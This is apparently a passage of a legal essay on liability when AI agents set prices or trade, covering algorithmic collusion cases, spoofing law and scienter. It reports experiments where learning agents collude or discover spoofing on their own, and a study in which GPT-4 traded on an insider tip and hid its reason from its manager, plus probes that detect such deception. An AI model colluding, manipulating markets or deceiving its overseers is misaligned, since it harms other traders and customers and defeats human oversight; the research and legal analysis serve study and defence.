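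| Hub and Spoke | Competitors take prices from the same outside supplier's software | That it uses the software, and perhaps that its rivals do too | Courts disagree |
| Predictable Agent | Each company writes rules for answering its rivals' prices | The rules, and usually their purpose | Hard to challenge without proof of agreement or bad intent |
| Digital Eye | Separate agents with profit as their goal learn to keep prices high | The goal, and perhaps nothing about the strategy | Untested, and most scholars expect the deployer to win |

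The first criminal case involved the Messenger scenario. In 2015, David Topkins pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon's marketplace. He and his competitors had agreed to use pricing software to coordinate their prices. The crime was that agreement, which the software let them carry out without further meetings.

A deployer in the Predictable Agent scenario can read its own rule and still misjudge what the rule will do. Sethi describes two booksellers whose programs priced the same biology textbook. One program charged 1.27059 times the other's price, and the other charged 0.99830 times the first one's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, until the book cost more than $23 million.

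Calder's pricing agent is an example of the Digital Eye scenario. Nobody programmed it to punish price cuts, and Calder's managers would have to study its behaviour to discover that it does.

### Experiments with pricing agents

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, reports the experiment that made lawyers take the Digital Eye seriously. In it, two simple learning programs set prices for competing simulated firms, which sold similar but not identical products. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so it had to learn what to do in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It kept a score for every price in every situation, updated the score after seeing its profit, and tried prices at random less often over time.

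The researchers measured collusion by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the level a monopolist would earn:

Profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the glove example, Calder earns $200 a week at $10 and $400 at $12. If $12 were the monopoly price and Calder still sold 100 boxes at $11.50, its profit would be $350, which is 75 per cent of the way from $200 to $400. On this measure, Calvano and colleagues typically found gains of 70 to 90 per cent. In their main example, the gain fell from 85 per cent with two firms to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

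High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program might not have learned that it could gain by undercutting. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other lowered its prices in response, and over the next few rounds both climbed back to their earlier prices. The first program lost more than it gained from the cut, which showed that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

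The programs needed at least several hundred thousand rounds for their behavior to stabilize. At one price a day, 400,000 rounds would take about 1,100 years. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then have to keep colluding with rivals it had not trained against. The language-model agents that Fish and colleagues tested largely overcame this problem, because they reached high prices within a few hundred rounds without being trained for the task. Their written plans suggest a possible reason for the high prices, since the agents wrote more about avoiding price wars under the instructions that produced the highest profits.

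In the 2026 experiments by Bichler and colleagues, the outcome depended on how the agents were set up, which makes it harder to predict what an agent like Calder's would do in a real market. Sethi cites some evidence from real markets, a study of pricing software at German petrol stations. Where only two stations were close to each other, margins didn't change if one adopted the software, but rose by 29 per cent if both did. The researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted it, and the study doesn't show whether anyone at the stations knew why margins had gone up.

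### Competitors that share pricing software

In a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy, competitors coordinate through a common partner. Lawyers call the agreement between the competitors the *rim*. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain wrote to film distributors demanding that they make rival cinemas charge more. The letter listed all the distributors, so each could see that its competitors had received the same demand, and they went along with it. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had talked to one another.

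Pricing software can be a hub too, and the leading cases concern a product that Cendyn licenses to hotels. It recommends room rates and has an autopilot setting that puts them into effect. Las Vegas hotel guests sued Cendyn and several hotels. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Bea (2025) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that competitors don't restrain trade merely by each buying the same advice. The hotels had started using the software at different times between 2004 and about 2014, and they could reject its prices, although Cendyn advertised that customers accepted them 90 per cent of the time. The guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reported in April that the Supreme Court had refused to hear the guests'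 appeal.

The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* overstated the ruling's reach when it warned that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny. The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves, so the court never decided whether the facts could support it. Bea also wrote that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information, and he left open whether a company restrains trade by giving a third party binding control of its prices. That last question is important for AI agents, which usually set the price themselves.

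Guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels had more success suing over the same software. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that they had plausibly alleged a price-fixing agreement between the hotels, according to Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes that it was the first federal appeals court to let such a claim past the opening stage. Alston & Bird (2026) conclude that the risk is greatest for companies that share non-public information and follow the software's recommendations closely.

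Willkie's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026) says that the two rulings "arguably" conflict. "Arguably" is the right word because the Atlantic City guests won on the kind of claim that the Las Vegas guests had abandoned. The Atlantic City hotels may still win, since a court must assume at this stage that the guests' allegations are true.

The Justice Department's main case was against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. For Hovenkamp, the legal question is what the landlords agreed to do. If competitors only send their data to a company that sends back a summary, they are exchanging information, which is often legal. If each also commits to charging the recommended price, they are fixing prices through a hub. A court described the landlords in a private lawsuit against RealPage as having agreed to set prices this way.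 Under the Justice Department's settlement of November 2025, RealPage can use only data that is at least 12 months old, and it must limit its reporting to statewide figures and accept a monitor.

That remedy may miss the main danger. The economist Joseph Harrington, whose work Sethi draws on heavily, argues that the harm comes from a shared objective, not shared data. A supplier could raise all its clients' prices a little at a time, watch each client's profits separately and stop when they no longer rise. It would then have found the price that maximises the clients' joint profits without combining their data. Harrington therefore proposes a different test: whether the average price a program's users charge rises as more competitors adopt it. If the program advises each client independently, the number of other clients shouldn't affect prices, but in the German petrol study it had a large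 effect.

In May 2026, Glad extended the Justice Department's position to general-purpose language models. Many AI companies train their models on what users type. Glad said a model can become a hub if competitors put confidential prices into it and follow its advice, provided that they know about the training or should know from the terms of service. "Should know" describes constructive knowledge, which is a strange standard for a prosecutor to use. A sales manager who clicked past the terms of service may have been careless, but after *Gypsum* carelessness isn't enough for a conviction.

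California amended its antitrust law with AB 325, which took effect in January 2026 and is separate from AB 316, the statute on AI defences. AB 325 covers the "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence prices. The statute prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. It also reduces what a claimant must allege at the start of a case.

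Hovenkamp thinks the coercion rule would have changed the result in *Gibson*. That seems doubtful on the facts Bea described, because the hotels could reject Cendyn's prices, and a high acceptance rate may only mean they liked the advice. The rule might work better against software whose prices are hard to refuse. Hovenkamp also mentions a case against a petrol-station pricing program that can send its prices straight to the pumps, but a station that chose this setting for convenience wouldn't have been coerced either.

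### Amazon's Project Nessie

The FTC has accused Amazon of raising prices with a program that it ran alone. According to the FTC's complaint, which Sethi summarises, Project Nessie predicted whether the online shop with the lowest price would follow an increase by Amazon. Amazon raised its price if that seemed likely, and the program reversed the increase if the other shop didn't follow. The FTC alleges that Nessie earned Amazon more than $1 billion between 2016 and 2018, and that Amazon switched it on and off at least eight times, pausing it when regulators were paying closer attention.

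In September 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss this claim, which relied on section 5 of the FTC Act rather than the Sherman Act. Section 5 bans "unfair methods of competition" and can cover a company acting alone. But an appeals court held in a 1984 case about petrol additives that, where there is no agreement, the FTC must show something oppressive about the conduct, such as an intent to harm competition.

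The claim therefore survived because of what people at Amazon allegedly knew and wanted. A company that switches off a program when regulators take an interest probably knows roughly what the program does. Calder's agent produces a similar result, but there is no similar record of what people at Calder knew or wanted. Even if the FTC found such a record, the clinics couldn't use section 5 to get their money back, because only the FTC can enforce it.

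### Awareness and foreseeability in EU law

EU law also lets companies adapt to what they see their rivals doing. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching an agreement. In two 2016 decisions, the EU's Court of Justice explained what a company must have known to be liable when a computer system or an outsider does the coordinating.

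In *Eturas*, Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a shared booking system. The administrator sent a message through the system announcing a 3 per cent cap on online discounts, then changed the software to apply it. The court held that sending the message didn't prove an agency had read it. But if an agency knew what the message said, a court could presume it had joined in, unless it had publicly objected, reported the plan to the authorities or rebutted the presumption with other evidence, such as a record of regularly granting bigger discounts. National courts could infer awareness from circumstantial evidence, as long as the agency had a chance to rebut it.

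Under this rule, an agency that never opens its messages is in a stronger position than one that reads them and does nothing. However, the rule makes a concerted practice easier to prove once a company has read the message, because it doesn't require a reply to the administrator.

*VM Remonts* concerned three companies that bid to supply food to schools in Latvia. One of them got help with its bid from an outside firm, which used a subcontractor. Without telling that company, somebody at the subcontractor used its bid to write the other two, setting each a fixed percentage below another. The court held that a company is liable for an independent contractor's part in a cartel in any one of three situations:

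- The contractor was really working under the company's direction or control.
- The company knew of the cartel's aims and intended to contribute to them.
- The company could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and was prepared to accept the risk.

The third condition doesn't require actual knowledge, so a European company that hires a pricing supplier has more reason to ask who else the supplier works for. Negligence alone isn't enough, however, because the company must have been prepared to accept the risk. A court would have to decide whether a company that never thought about the risk can have accepted it.

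For a company's own pricing agent, the condition about control is the most relevant. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare an algorithm to an employee or consultant under the firm's direction, so the agent's conduct would be easy to attribute to the company. The Commission can fine a company for negligent as well as intentional infringements. But there has to be an infringement first, and an agent that only reads and reacts to public prices may not have entered into a concerted practice with anyone.

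### Sethi's argument that a collusive algorithm is an agreement

Sethi believes that American courts can already deal with such agents and that no new statute is necessary. The argument runs as follows:

1. Tacit collusion is a form of joint action. When one company raises its price and another follows in the expectation that both will keep to it, they have reached an understanding.
2. Courts allow it only because a ban would do more harm than good, given the problems of proof and remedy.
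3. Algorithms solve the problem of proof. Experts can read a simple program's rules. They can run a copy of a more complicated one in a simulated market and see whether it punishes price cuts.
4. Algorithms also solve the problem of remedy. A court can order a company to delete or retrain a program without setting any prices, and the features that make a program collusive are separate from those that make it useful.
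5. Using a collusive algorithm is therefore an avoidable act, like the announcement at the estate agents' dinner, and it supports a finding of tacit agreement.
6. Nothing else is necessary. In particular, nobody has to have intended to collude.

The weakest premise in Sethi's argument is that only practical problems keep tacit collusion legal. Sethi's own footnotes quote *In re Flat Glass*, a 2004 Third Circuit decision that gives two reasons for allowing it: courts have no workable remedy, and it isn't an agreement within the meaning of the Sherman Act. A better remedy would address only the first reason.

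The claim about proof is partly right. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, an expert could print out a program's entire strategy because it covered only 225 situations. A language model can react to the wording of its instructions, the layout of the price history and anything else in its input, so good behavior in a test may be little guide to what it will do after somebody at Calder rewrites a sentence of the instructions. Bad behavior in a test would still be useful evidence. If Calder's agent repeatedly answered a forced price cut with two weeks at $10 and then returned to $12, that would be difficult to explain as ordinary competition.

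Sethi is too confident that collusive features are easy to separate from useful ones. One of the article's "unambiguous examples" of a collusive rule sets the price at 0.998 times a rival's. But a shop that always charges 0.2 per cent less than its competitor follows this rule. If two glove sellers used it and took turns repricing, they would drive the price from $12 to about $10 in 91 moves. The rule also raises the price when a rival does, and a fast program can discourage rivals from cutting prices if they know it will respond at once. Whether these effects outweigh the discount depends on the market, so an expert can't tell from one line of code.

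The proposed remedies have a similar problem. Sethi suggests keeping rivals' past prices out of an agent's memory while letting it respond to current or recent ones. But the programs in the 2020 experiment stored only one previous round and colluded anyway, so recent prices may be all an agent needs to collude. The other suggestion is to penalize collusion in the agent's reward, much as Byrd did for spoofing. This is more promising, but someone must first define collusion in a way a program can measure.

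### Harrington's alternative and the missing agreement

Harrington accepts that collusion by independent learning agents doesn't fit existing law and would prohibit certain properties of pricing algorithms directly. To identify these properties, researchers would train many algorithms in simulated markets and separate those that ended up competing from those that kept prices high. They would look for properties common in the high-price algorithms and rare in the others, then check how prices change when algorithms can't have those properties. A company would break the rule by using an algorithm with a prohibited property, such as a tendency to punish price cuts. Gregory Schwartz's proposed duty of care for pricing algorithms would focus on the company's carelessness instead.

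Critics can object that both proposals get rid of the agreement requirement. Sethi replies that courts have long cared more about economic substance than legal form, and cites *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), where the Supreme Court held that a parent company can't conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns, even though they are legally separate companies. This doesn't answer the objection, because *Copperweld* shows that some agreements fall outside Section 1 but doesn't show that a company can violate Section 1 without an agreement.

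It is also unclear who the parties to Sethi's agreement are. Suppose Calder's rival has no pricing software. Its sales manager cut the price twice, lost money both times and gave up. Testing Calder's agent would show that it punishes price cuts, but not whether the rival had agreed to anything. If the rival isn't a party, Calder has agreed with no one. If it is a party, it is liable for the whole loss, like everyone in an antitrust conspiracy. The two companies together sell 200 boxes a week at $2 too much, so the overcharge is $400 a week, or $1,200 after tripling. The clinics could collect all of it from the rival, which did nothing except stop cutting its prices.

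Sethi could answer that Section 1 should cover only markets where both competitors use collusive algorithms. That would make the theory more plausible, but the clinics pay $12 in either case, and the human rival was only responding to Calder's agent.

Harrington's proposal avoids this difficulty by openly removing the agreement element. A court could examine Calder's agent without examining the rival. But a legislature would probably have to adopt the proposal. The FTC might try to use section 5 instead, but under the 1984 precedent it would have to show bad intent or something similarly oppressive, and nobody at Calder intended that. Regulators would also need a list of properties that works for language models as well as for small programs, and the experiments so far don't provide one.

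Another reason for caution about stretching the Sherman Act is that Section 1 also defines a crime, so a broad reading of "agreement" in a civil case could later be applied in a prosecution. Sethi's statement that antitrust liability doesn't require a guilty mind is true of civil liability, but in a criminal case *Gypsum* still protects a manager who had no idea what the agent was doing.

### Calder's position

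Calder has a strong defence under Section 1 on the original facts. Its agent reads public prices and posts its own, and no person or program has exchanged promises or confidential data with a rival.

The defence doesn't depend on Calder's ignorance. Suppose the sales manager studies the price history, works out that the agent punishes price cuts and leaves it running because margins are good. If Calder's treasurer knowingly left the spoofing agent running, that knowledge could decide the case. The sales manager's knowledge changes very little, because she is in the same position as a petrol station owner who watches the sign across the road. It might help the FTC prove intent under section 5, but it doesn't create an agreement with anyone. A duty to monitor the agent wouldn't by itself establish a Section 1 violation either, since Calder could monitor it perfectly and find nothing that Section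 1 prohibits.

Knowledge about the rivals matters more. Suppose the developer licenses the same agent to Calder's two main competitors and trains it on all three companies' confidential sales figures. If the sales manager writes, "All three of us are on it now, so nobody will undercut us," a clinic has evidence close to the letter in *Interstate Circuit*. If she doesn't know who the other customers are, it is hard to say she joined a common plan. A European court might still ask whether Calder could have foreseen the coordination and accepted the risk. Under AB 325, the agent would probably count as a common pricing algorithm, but the clinic would still need to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

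The agents might also communicate directly. Suppose Calder's agent messages a rival's agent, offering to stay at $12 if the rival does, and the rival's agent accepts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, lets programs form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did. Price-fixing deals aren't enforceable contracts, but a civil court could use the same reasoning to find that the two companies had agreed. A prosecutor would have no criminal case until a person knew about the deal. If the sales manager reads the messages and keeps the price at $12, she has joined the agreement herself, and the messages record its terms.

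## Securities law: proving scienter when software chose the trades

Calder's ignorance can decide a securities case, though it hardly mattered in antitrust, where there was no agreement to know about. The trading agent's bids misled other traders and Calder kept the profit, so most of the argument will be about *scienter*, the intent to deceive or manipulate that the main US fraud rule requires.

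The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made Rule 10b-5 under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The section bans any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with buying or selling securities. The leading case on the state of mind it requires is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), which concerned auditors who failed to discover a fraud. Leston Nay, the president of a small Chicago brokerage, took customers' money for "escrow" accounts that didn't exist. He let nobody else open his mail, even when he was away. After his suicide note revealed the fraud, the customers sued the brokerage's auditors, arguing that a proper audit would have uncovered the mail rule and then the fraud. They accused the auditors only of "inexcusable negligence".

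The Court held that negligence wasn't enough. It relied mainly on the wording of the statute, especially "manipulative", which it called virtually a term of art for wilful conduct designed to deceive investors. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought negligence could hurt an investor as badly as deception. He was right about the harm, but the words Congress chose describe a scheme.

Calder's treasurer is in much the same position as the auditors, since the unread order log would have revealed the spoofing. Calder is less sympathetic because it profited from its own trades, whereas the auditors had missed someone else's fraud, but the treasurer's failure was still carelessness rather than intent.

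### A different state of mind for each charge

In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC also has to prove scienter under Rule 10b-5, even when it only wants an order to stop the conduct. But the Court held that negligence is enough under the second and third paragraphs of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers fraud in the offer or sale of securities. The second paragraph prohibits obtaining money through an untrue or misleading statement, and the third prohibits a course of business that "operates or would operate as a fraud or deceit upon the purchaser". The Court said that this language concerns the effect on investors, not the seller's culpability.

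Futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, have their own statute and regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The required state of mind varies just as much in futures law.

| Charge | Market | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Futures and similar contracts | Intent to cancel the order, at the time of placing it |
| Rule 10b-5 | Shares and other securities | Intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud; lower courts also accept severe recklessness |
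| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Futures, swaps and commodities | Intent or recklessness |
| Disrupting trading at the close | Futures and similar contracts | Intent or recklessness |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | Sales of securities | Negligence |
| Trading at a worse price than the best one available | Futures and similar contracts | None |

A futures trader could escape a spoofing charge and still be liable for the same orders. In guidance from 2013, the CFTC said that spoofing requires some intent "beyond recklessness". But its earlier Rule 180.1, a general ban on fraud and manipulation, covers devices used "intentionally or recklessly", and the CFTC applies it whether or not the conduct produced an artificial price.

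The law firm Clifford Chance objects to applying the recklessness standard to manipulation. It argues that Congress borrowed the statute's language from securities law and must have borrowed the scienter requirement too, and that the CFTC's wording encourages courts to misapply that requirement. The rule's text goes against this argument, but *Hochfelder* supports it, because the Court held there that a regulator's rule can't reach further than the statute behind it. A company that never checked its agent can make better use of the CFTC's (2011) statement, when it adopted the rule, that it was imposing no new duties of "inquiry, diligence, or disclosure". Failing to monitor an agent therefore doesn't breach Rule 180.1 by itself, though it may be evidence of recklessness.

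### Recklessness and the unread log

*Hochfelder* left open whether recklessness could count as scienter under Rule 10b-5. Lower courts have since decided that it can, but they define recklessness narrowly. In a 1977 case that the CFTC quotes, a federal appeals court required an extreme departure from ordinary care and a danger of misleading investors that the defendant either knew of or "must have been aware of" because it was so obvious.

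The phrase "must have been aware" is ambiguous. It could mean that obviousness is evidence that the defendant noticed the danger, or that a sufficiently obvious danger is enough for scienter even if the defendant didn't notice it. The Ninth Circuit takes the first view and asks about the defendant's actual state of mind. A treasurer who never thought about spoofing should win there if the court believes them, but could lose under the second reading.

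How obvious the danger was depends on who runs the agent. A trading firm with a compliance department would find it hard to claim it had never heard of software learning to spoof. A wholesaler's treasurer could claim this more believably. That claim would weaken if the developer had described the risk in its manual, or if the account earned returns that most treasurers would question, such as 40 per cent in a year when its shares barely moved.

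Investors who sue privately must also satisfy the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which Congress passed to discourage abusive lawsuits. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tellabs, Inc. v. Issues* (2007) explains that the Act requires them to set out in detail facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. The Harvard Law Review's *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act "Strong Inference" Pleading Standard* (2007) reports that the appeals courts disagreed about what this meant until *Tellabs* settled it. The inference must be "cogent" and at least as strong as any innocent explanation of the same facts.

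A tie therefore goes to the investor. But the Act also generally prevents investors from demanding the defendant's documents until the judge has ruled on the complaint. A trader who lost money to Calder might reconstruct the spoofing from market data, but couldn't yet see the treasurer's emails. Calder's innocent explanation, that the agent learned to spoof and nobody noticed, would be quite believable, especially since agents have done this in experiments. But those experiments also make the danger more obvious, which helps investors argue that Calder was reckless.

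The SEC and prosecutors don't have to meet this pleading standard. They can also demand documents while they investigate, which makes them much better placed than investors to find out whether anyone knew.

### Whose scienter counts as the company's

Courts need a rule for deciding when a company has scienter. *Structural Scienter* (Erickson 2024) sorts the federal appeals courts into three groups. Four circuits broadly follow the ordinary rule for employers and attribute an employee's intent to the company. The Sixth Circuit is associated with a narrower approach that looks to senior managers. The Second and Ninth Circuits have said they are open to "collective scienter", in which an investor need not identify one guilty individual, but neither had relied on it to let a case proceed when the paper was written.

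This disagreement could affect the case of the clerk who notices the spoofing and tells nobody. The clerk's knowledge wouldn't count under the senior-manager approach, but an investor could at least argue that it counts under the ordinary employer rule.

Collective scienter is of limited help to investors when an agent chose the trades. When *Tellabs* returned to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, the judges imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. A court could infer that somebody senior knew the truth, even if the investors couldn't say who, because such an announcement would have to pass through people who knew the sales figures. An agent's orders don't pass through anybody, so Calder's agent could spoof ten thousand times without giving a court reason to infer that a manager had approved it.

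Erickson would let courts treat a company's structure and compliance efforts as a proxy for its intent, because a structure that keeps information from the people at the top protects them from having scienter and also makes fraud easier. Federal sentencing guidelines already take account of a convicted company's compliance programme in a similar way. Erickson's proposal would give Calder a reason to have somebody read the log.

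A poor structure, however, may result from carelessness. The customers in *Hochfelder* also complained about a weak system that nobody had examined, and they lost. *Structural Scienter* is more persuasive when a company deliberately kept bad news from its managers. If Calder just never gave anyone the job of checking trades, a court that called this scienter would in effect be imposing liability for negligence.

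### How prosecutors proved Michael Coscia's intent

The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) is the best guide to proving intent when software placed the orders. Coscia traded futures in 2011 using two programs he had commissioned from a programmer, Jeremiah Park. In one copper trade, the software first offered five contracts for sale slightly above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at rising prices, which made demand seem to grow until somebody bought the five contracts. Next, it used large sell orders totalling 184 contracts to buy five contracts back at a lower price. It cancelled each set of large orders as soon as the five contracts had traded. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times over ten weeks and made $1.4 million.

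A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and he received a three-year prison sentence. On appeal he argued, among other things, that the evidence didn't support the spoofing conviction. Prosecutors had to show that he intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them, not just that he later canceled nearly all of them.

Some of the proof came from the program's design. Park, who built the software, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were there to "pump" the market. The program canceled a large order after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, when somebody started to fill it, or when the small order on the other side had gone through. Canceling a partly filled order suggests that Coscia didn't want the trade, because a trader who wants to buy 50 contracts doesn't normally withdraw the offer when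 somebody begins to accept it.

The trading record supported Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 per cent of Coscia's small orders were filled, but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones. Only 0.57 per cent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent for other high-frequency traders. His average order was almost 16 times the size of his average trade, while for other traders this ratio ranged from about 0.9 to 2.6.

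Before the trial, the CFTC asked Coscia why the program cancelled large orders that were at risk of being filled. "That's just how it was programmed," he answered, adding that he didn't give it much thought. This was a poor answer from Coscia because the programmer told the jury what Coscia had asked for. Calder's treasurer could say nearly the same thing truthfully.

### What is left of the proof when the strategy was learned

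Suppose the trading record of Calder's agent exactly matched Coscia's, except that the agent traded shares. The figures would still be strong evidence that it placed its large bids to be seen rather than filled. An expert could add evidence by running a copy of the agent in a simulated market and sending sellers towards its large bids. If the agent withdrew the bids every time, it would be hard to argue that it placed them to buy shares.

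At Coscia's trial, the trading figures were evidence of his intent because he had ordered the program that produced them. The Seventh Circuit didn't think any single item of evidence necessarily established spoofing, but it upheld his conviction on the evidence as a whole. Without the testimony of Park, the programmer, the figures would show what the software did but not whether any human wanted it.

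A prosecutor would need other evidence in place of Park's, which might come from how the agent was trained or chosen. If an engineer had set the agent's reward so that it lost points whenever a large order was filled, that penalty would be another form of Park's second cancellation rule. If the developer offered five trained agents, and somebody at Calder picked the most profitable after seeing that it cancelled 99.9 per cent of its large bids, that person would know roughly what strategy they were buying.

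When software chose the trades, the simplest way to prove scienter is through a person who later learned what it was doing and let it continue. Spoofing requires an intent to cancel, not an intent to harm anyone. A futures trader who learns that an agent always cancels its large bids, and keeps it running because the strategy is profitable, intends the next bid to be cancelled too. This wouldn't prove the trader's intent for bids placed before the discovery.

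Writing the code doesn't by itself prove a programmer's intent. Jitesh Thakkar built custom trading software for Navinder Sarao, a British futures trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing, and US prosecutors charged Thakkar with helping him. In 2019 the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. Intent would be even harder to prove against a developer whose general-purpose agent learned to spoof on its own, because Thakkar built his tool for a single customer, to that customer's specification.

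### What trading agents have done in experiments

In Byrd's experiment, an agent rewarded for trading gains discovered spoofing by itself. *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (Takanobu Mizuta, 2020) had earlier reported a similar result. Mizuta ran a genetic algorithm in a simulated market, where it tried many trading plans, kept the most profitable, varied them and repeated the process. The algorithm had no instruction to manipulate the market, but it arrived at manipulation as the best strategy available.

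Both agents learned in markets that reacted to their orders, which is legally relevant. An agent trained only on recorded prices can't learn that a fake bid moves other traders, because recorded prices don't respond to its orders. Spoofing is much more foreseeable if the agent trains in a simulation with traders who respond, or keeps learning after launch. Calder's treasurer could find out which of these applied by asking the developer one question, but a treasurer who knew nothing about the subject wouldn't know to ask it.

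Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied a different kind of misconduct in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They simulated a market in which several traders have private information about an asset's value. If they all trade heavily on it, the price soon reflects what they know and the profit disappears, so they would earn more as a group by holding back. Each trader used a simple program that learned by trial and error and couldn't communicate with the others, and the programs learned to hold back.

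The programs reached this result in two ways. When there was little random trading, a program could detect a rival's heavy trading from the price, and it responded by trading heavily itself, much as Calder's pricing agent punishes a price cut. When random trading hid the rivals' behaviour, the programs avoided heavy trading because of a flaw in how they learned. If a program tried heavy trading and got a poor result by chance, it gave that choice a low score and stopped trying it. The score was then never corrected, even though heavy trading would have been profitable. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this "artificial stupidity".

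An investor would struggle to identify the "manipulative or deceptive device" that Rule 10b-5 requires, because none of the programs placed a fake order or made a false statement. This is a bigger obstacle to liability here than scienter, so a treasurer who understood the whole pattern might be no more liable than one who didn't.

Language models raise another problem, because they can read a tip and write a report. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes a simulation in which GPT-4 managed a portfolio at a fictional firm that badly needed a good quarter. Management had made clear that it disapproved of insider trading, but a colleague sent GPT-4 news of a secret merger. GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs, and in about 90 per cent of those it hid the real reason from its manager.

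GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current models. The scenario is still useful for testing ways to detect such deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained simple detectors on the internal activity of a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on several kinds of deception, including concealed insider trading. The detectors caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers when set to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The researchers still thought such detectors insufficient as a robust defence. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the model's internal activity, so it would depend on the developer to run the detectors.

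An agent's false report can help its deployer in court. If the treasurer asked why the agent had bought the shares and it answered "market trends", the report is evidence that the treasurer was deceived too. SEC rules on insider trading are hard to apply to agents because they depend on whether the trader was "aware" of the inside information. A company has a defence if the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the information and the company had reasonable policies to prevent insider trading. When an agent decides, there is no such individual. Calder would presumably argue that no human was aware of the information, and the SEC would answer that the defence requires a human decision-maker.

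### Signals and effects in EU and UK law

The deployer's state of mind matters much less under European law. Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect in 2016, an order is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it secures an artificial price. The article mentions algorithmic trading and cancelled orders. The UK kept this definition when it left the EU.

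If Calder's agent had traded in Paris or London, the regulator could begin with the bids and their likely effect. Calder could fall outside this part of the definition by establishing that it had legitimate reasons for the orders and that the orders conformed to a market practice the regulator had formally accepted. The agent's opacity would then hurt Calder, because a treasurer who can't say why the agent placed the bids can't easily show that the reasons were legitimate.

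English judges had accepted this kind of liability before the Regulation existed. In *Winterflood Securities v Financial Services Authority* (2010), a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, had taken part in trades that distorted a small company's share price. It argued that it hadn't intended to distort the price, but the Court of Appeal held that the regulator didn't have to prove that intent.

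Intent still matters in European law, however, because it is hard to distinguish a false signal from an ordinary unfilled bid without some idea of purpose. A supplementary EU regulation describes spoofing as placing large orders on one side of the market to trade on the other, then removing the orders that had "no intention to be executed". Since orders don't have intentions, a regulator has to infer the purpose from the pattern, as the jury in Chicago partly did, but it doesn't then have to find a person who had that purpose.

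Fault can still affect how severe the response is. Regulators consider a company's degree of responsibility when they set a penalty. EU countries must make market manipulation a crime in serious cases, but only when somebody commits it intentionally. The main UK criminal offence of creating a misleading impression in the market likewise requires that a person intended to create that impression. Calder could therefore be fined for spoofing that nobody intended, while prosecutors would have no basis for charging anyone who works there.

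### The case against intent tests and the case for them

Gina-Gail Fletcher, a law professor at Duke University, argues in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021) that US law is badly prepared for trading software that learns. Liability for manipulation depends on scienter, so the law deters manipulation only if courts can recognise bad intent. If a company's agent finds a manipulative strategy unaided, the company can make as much money as Coscia did, and other traders lose just as much, but a court would find no bad intent.

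In a later, broader article on regulation, *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets*, Fletcher and Le (2022) conclude that existing rules leave gaps when applied to AI. They suggest that future rules should focus on the people who develop AI and the data it uses, and they are sceptical of leaving the industry to regulate itself. Better data wouldn't have helped much with Byrd's agent, though, because it learned to spoof from its own profitable orders.

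The best reason to keep an intent test is that honest traders cancel orders all the time. Coscia told the Seventh Circuit that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders, and that nothing tangible separated him from the rest. The court answered that his intent set him apart. A trader whose order cancels itself unless the market fills it immediately still hopes to make a sale, while a spoofer hopes to avoid one.

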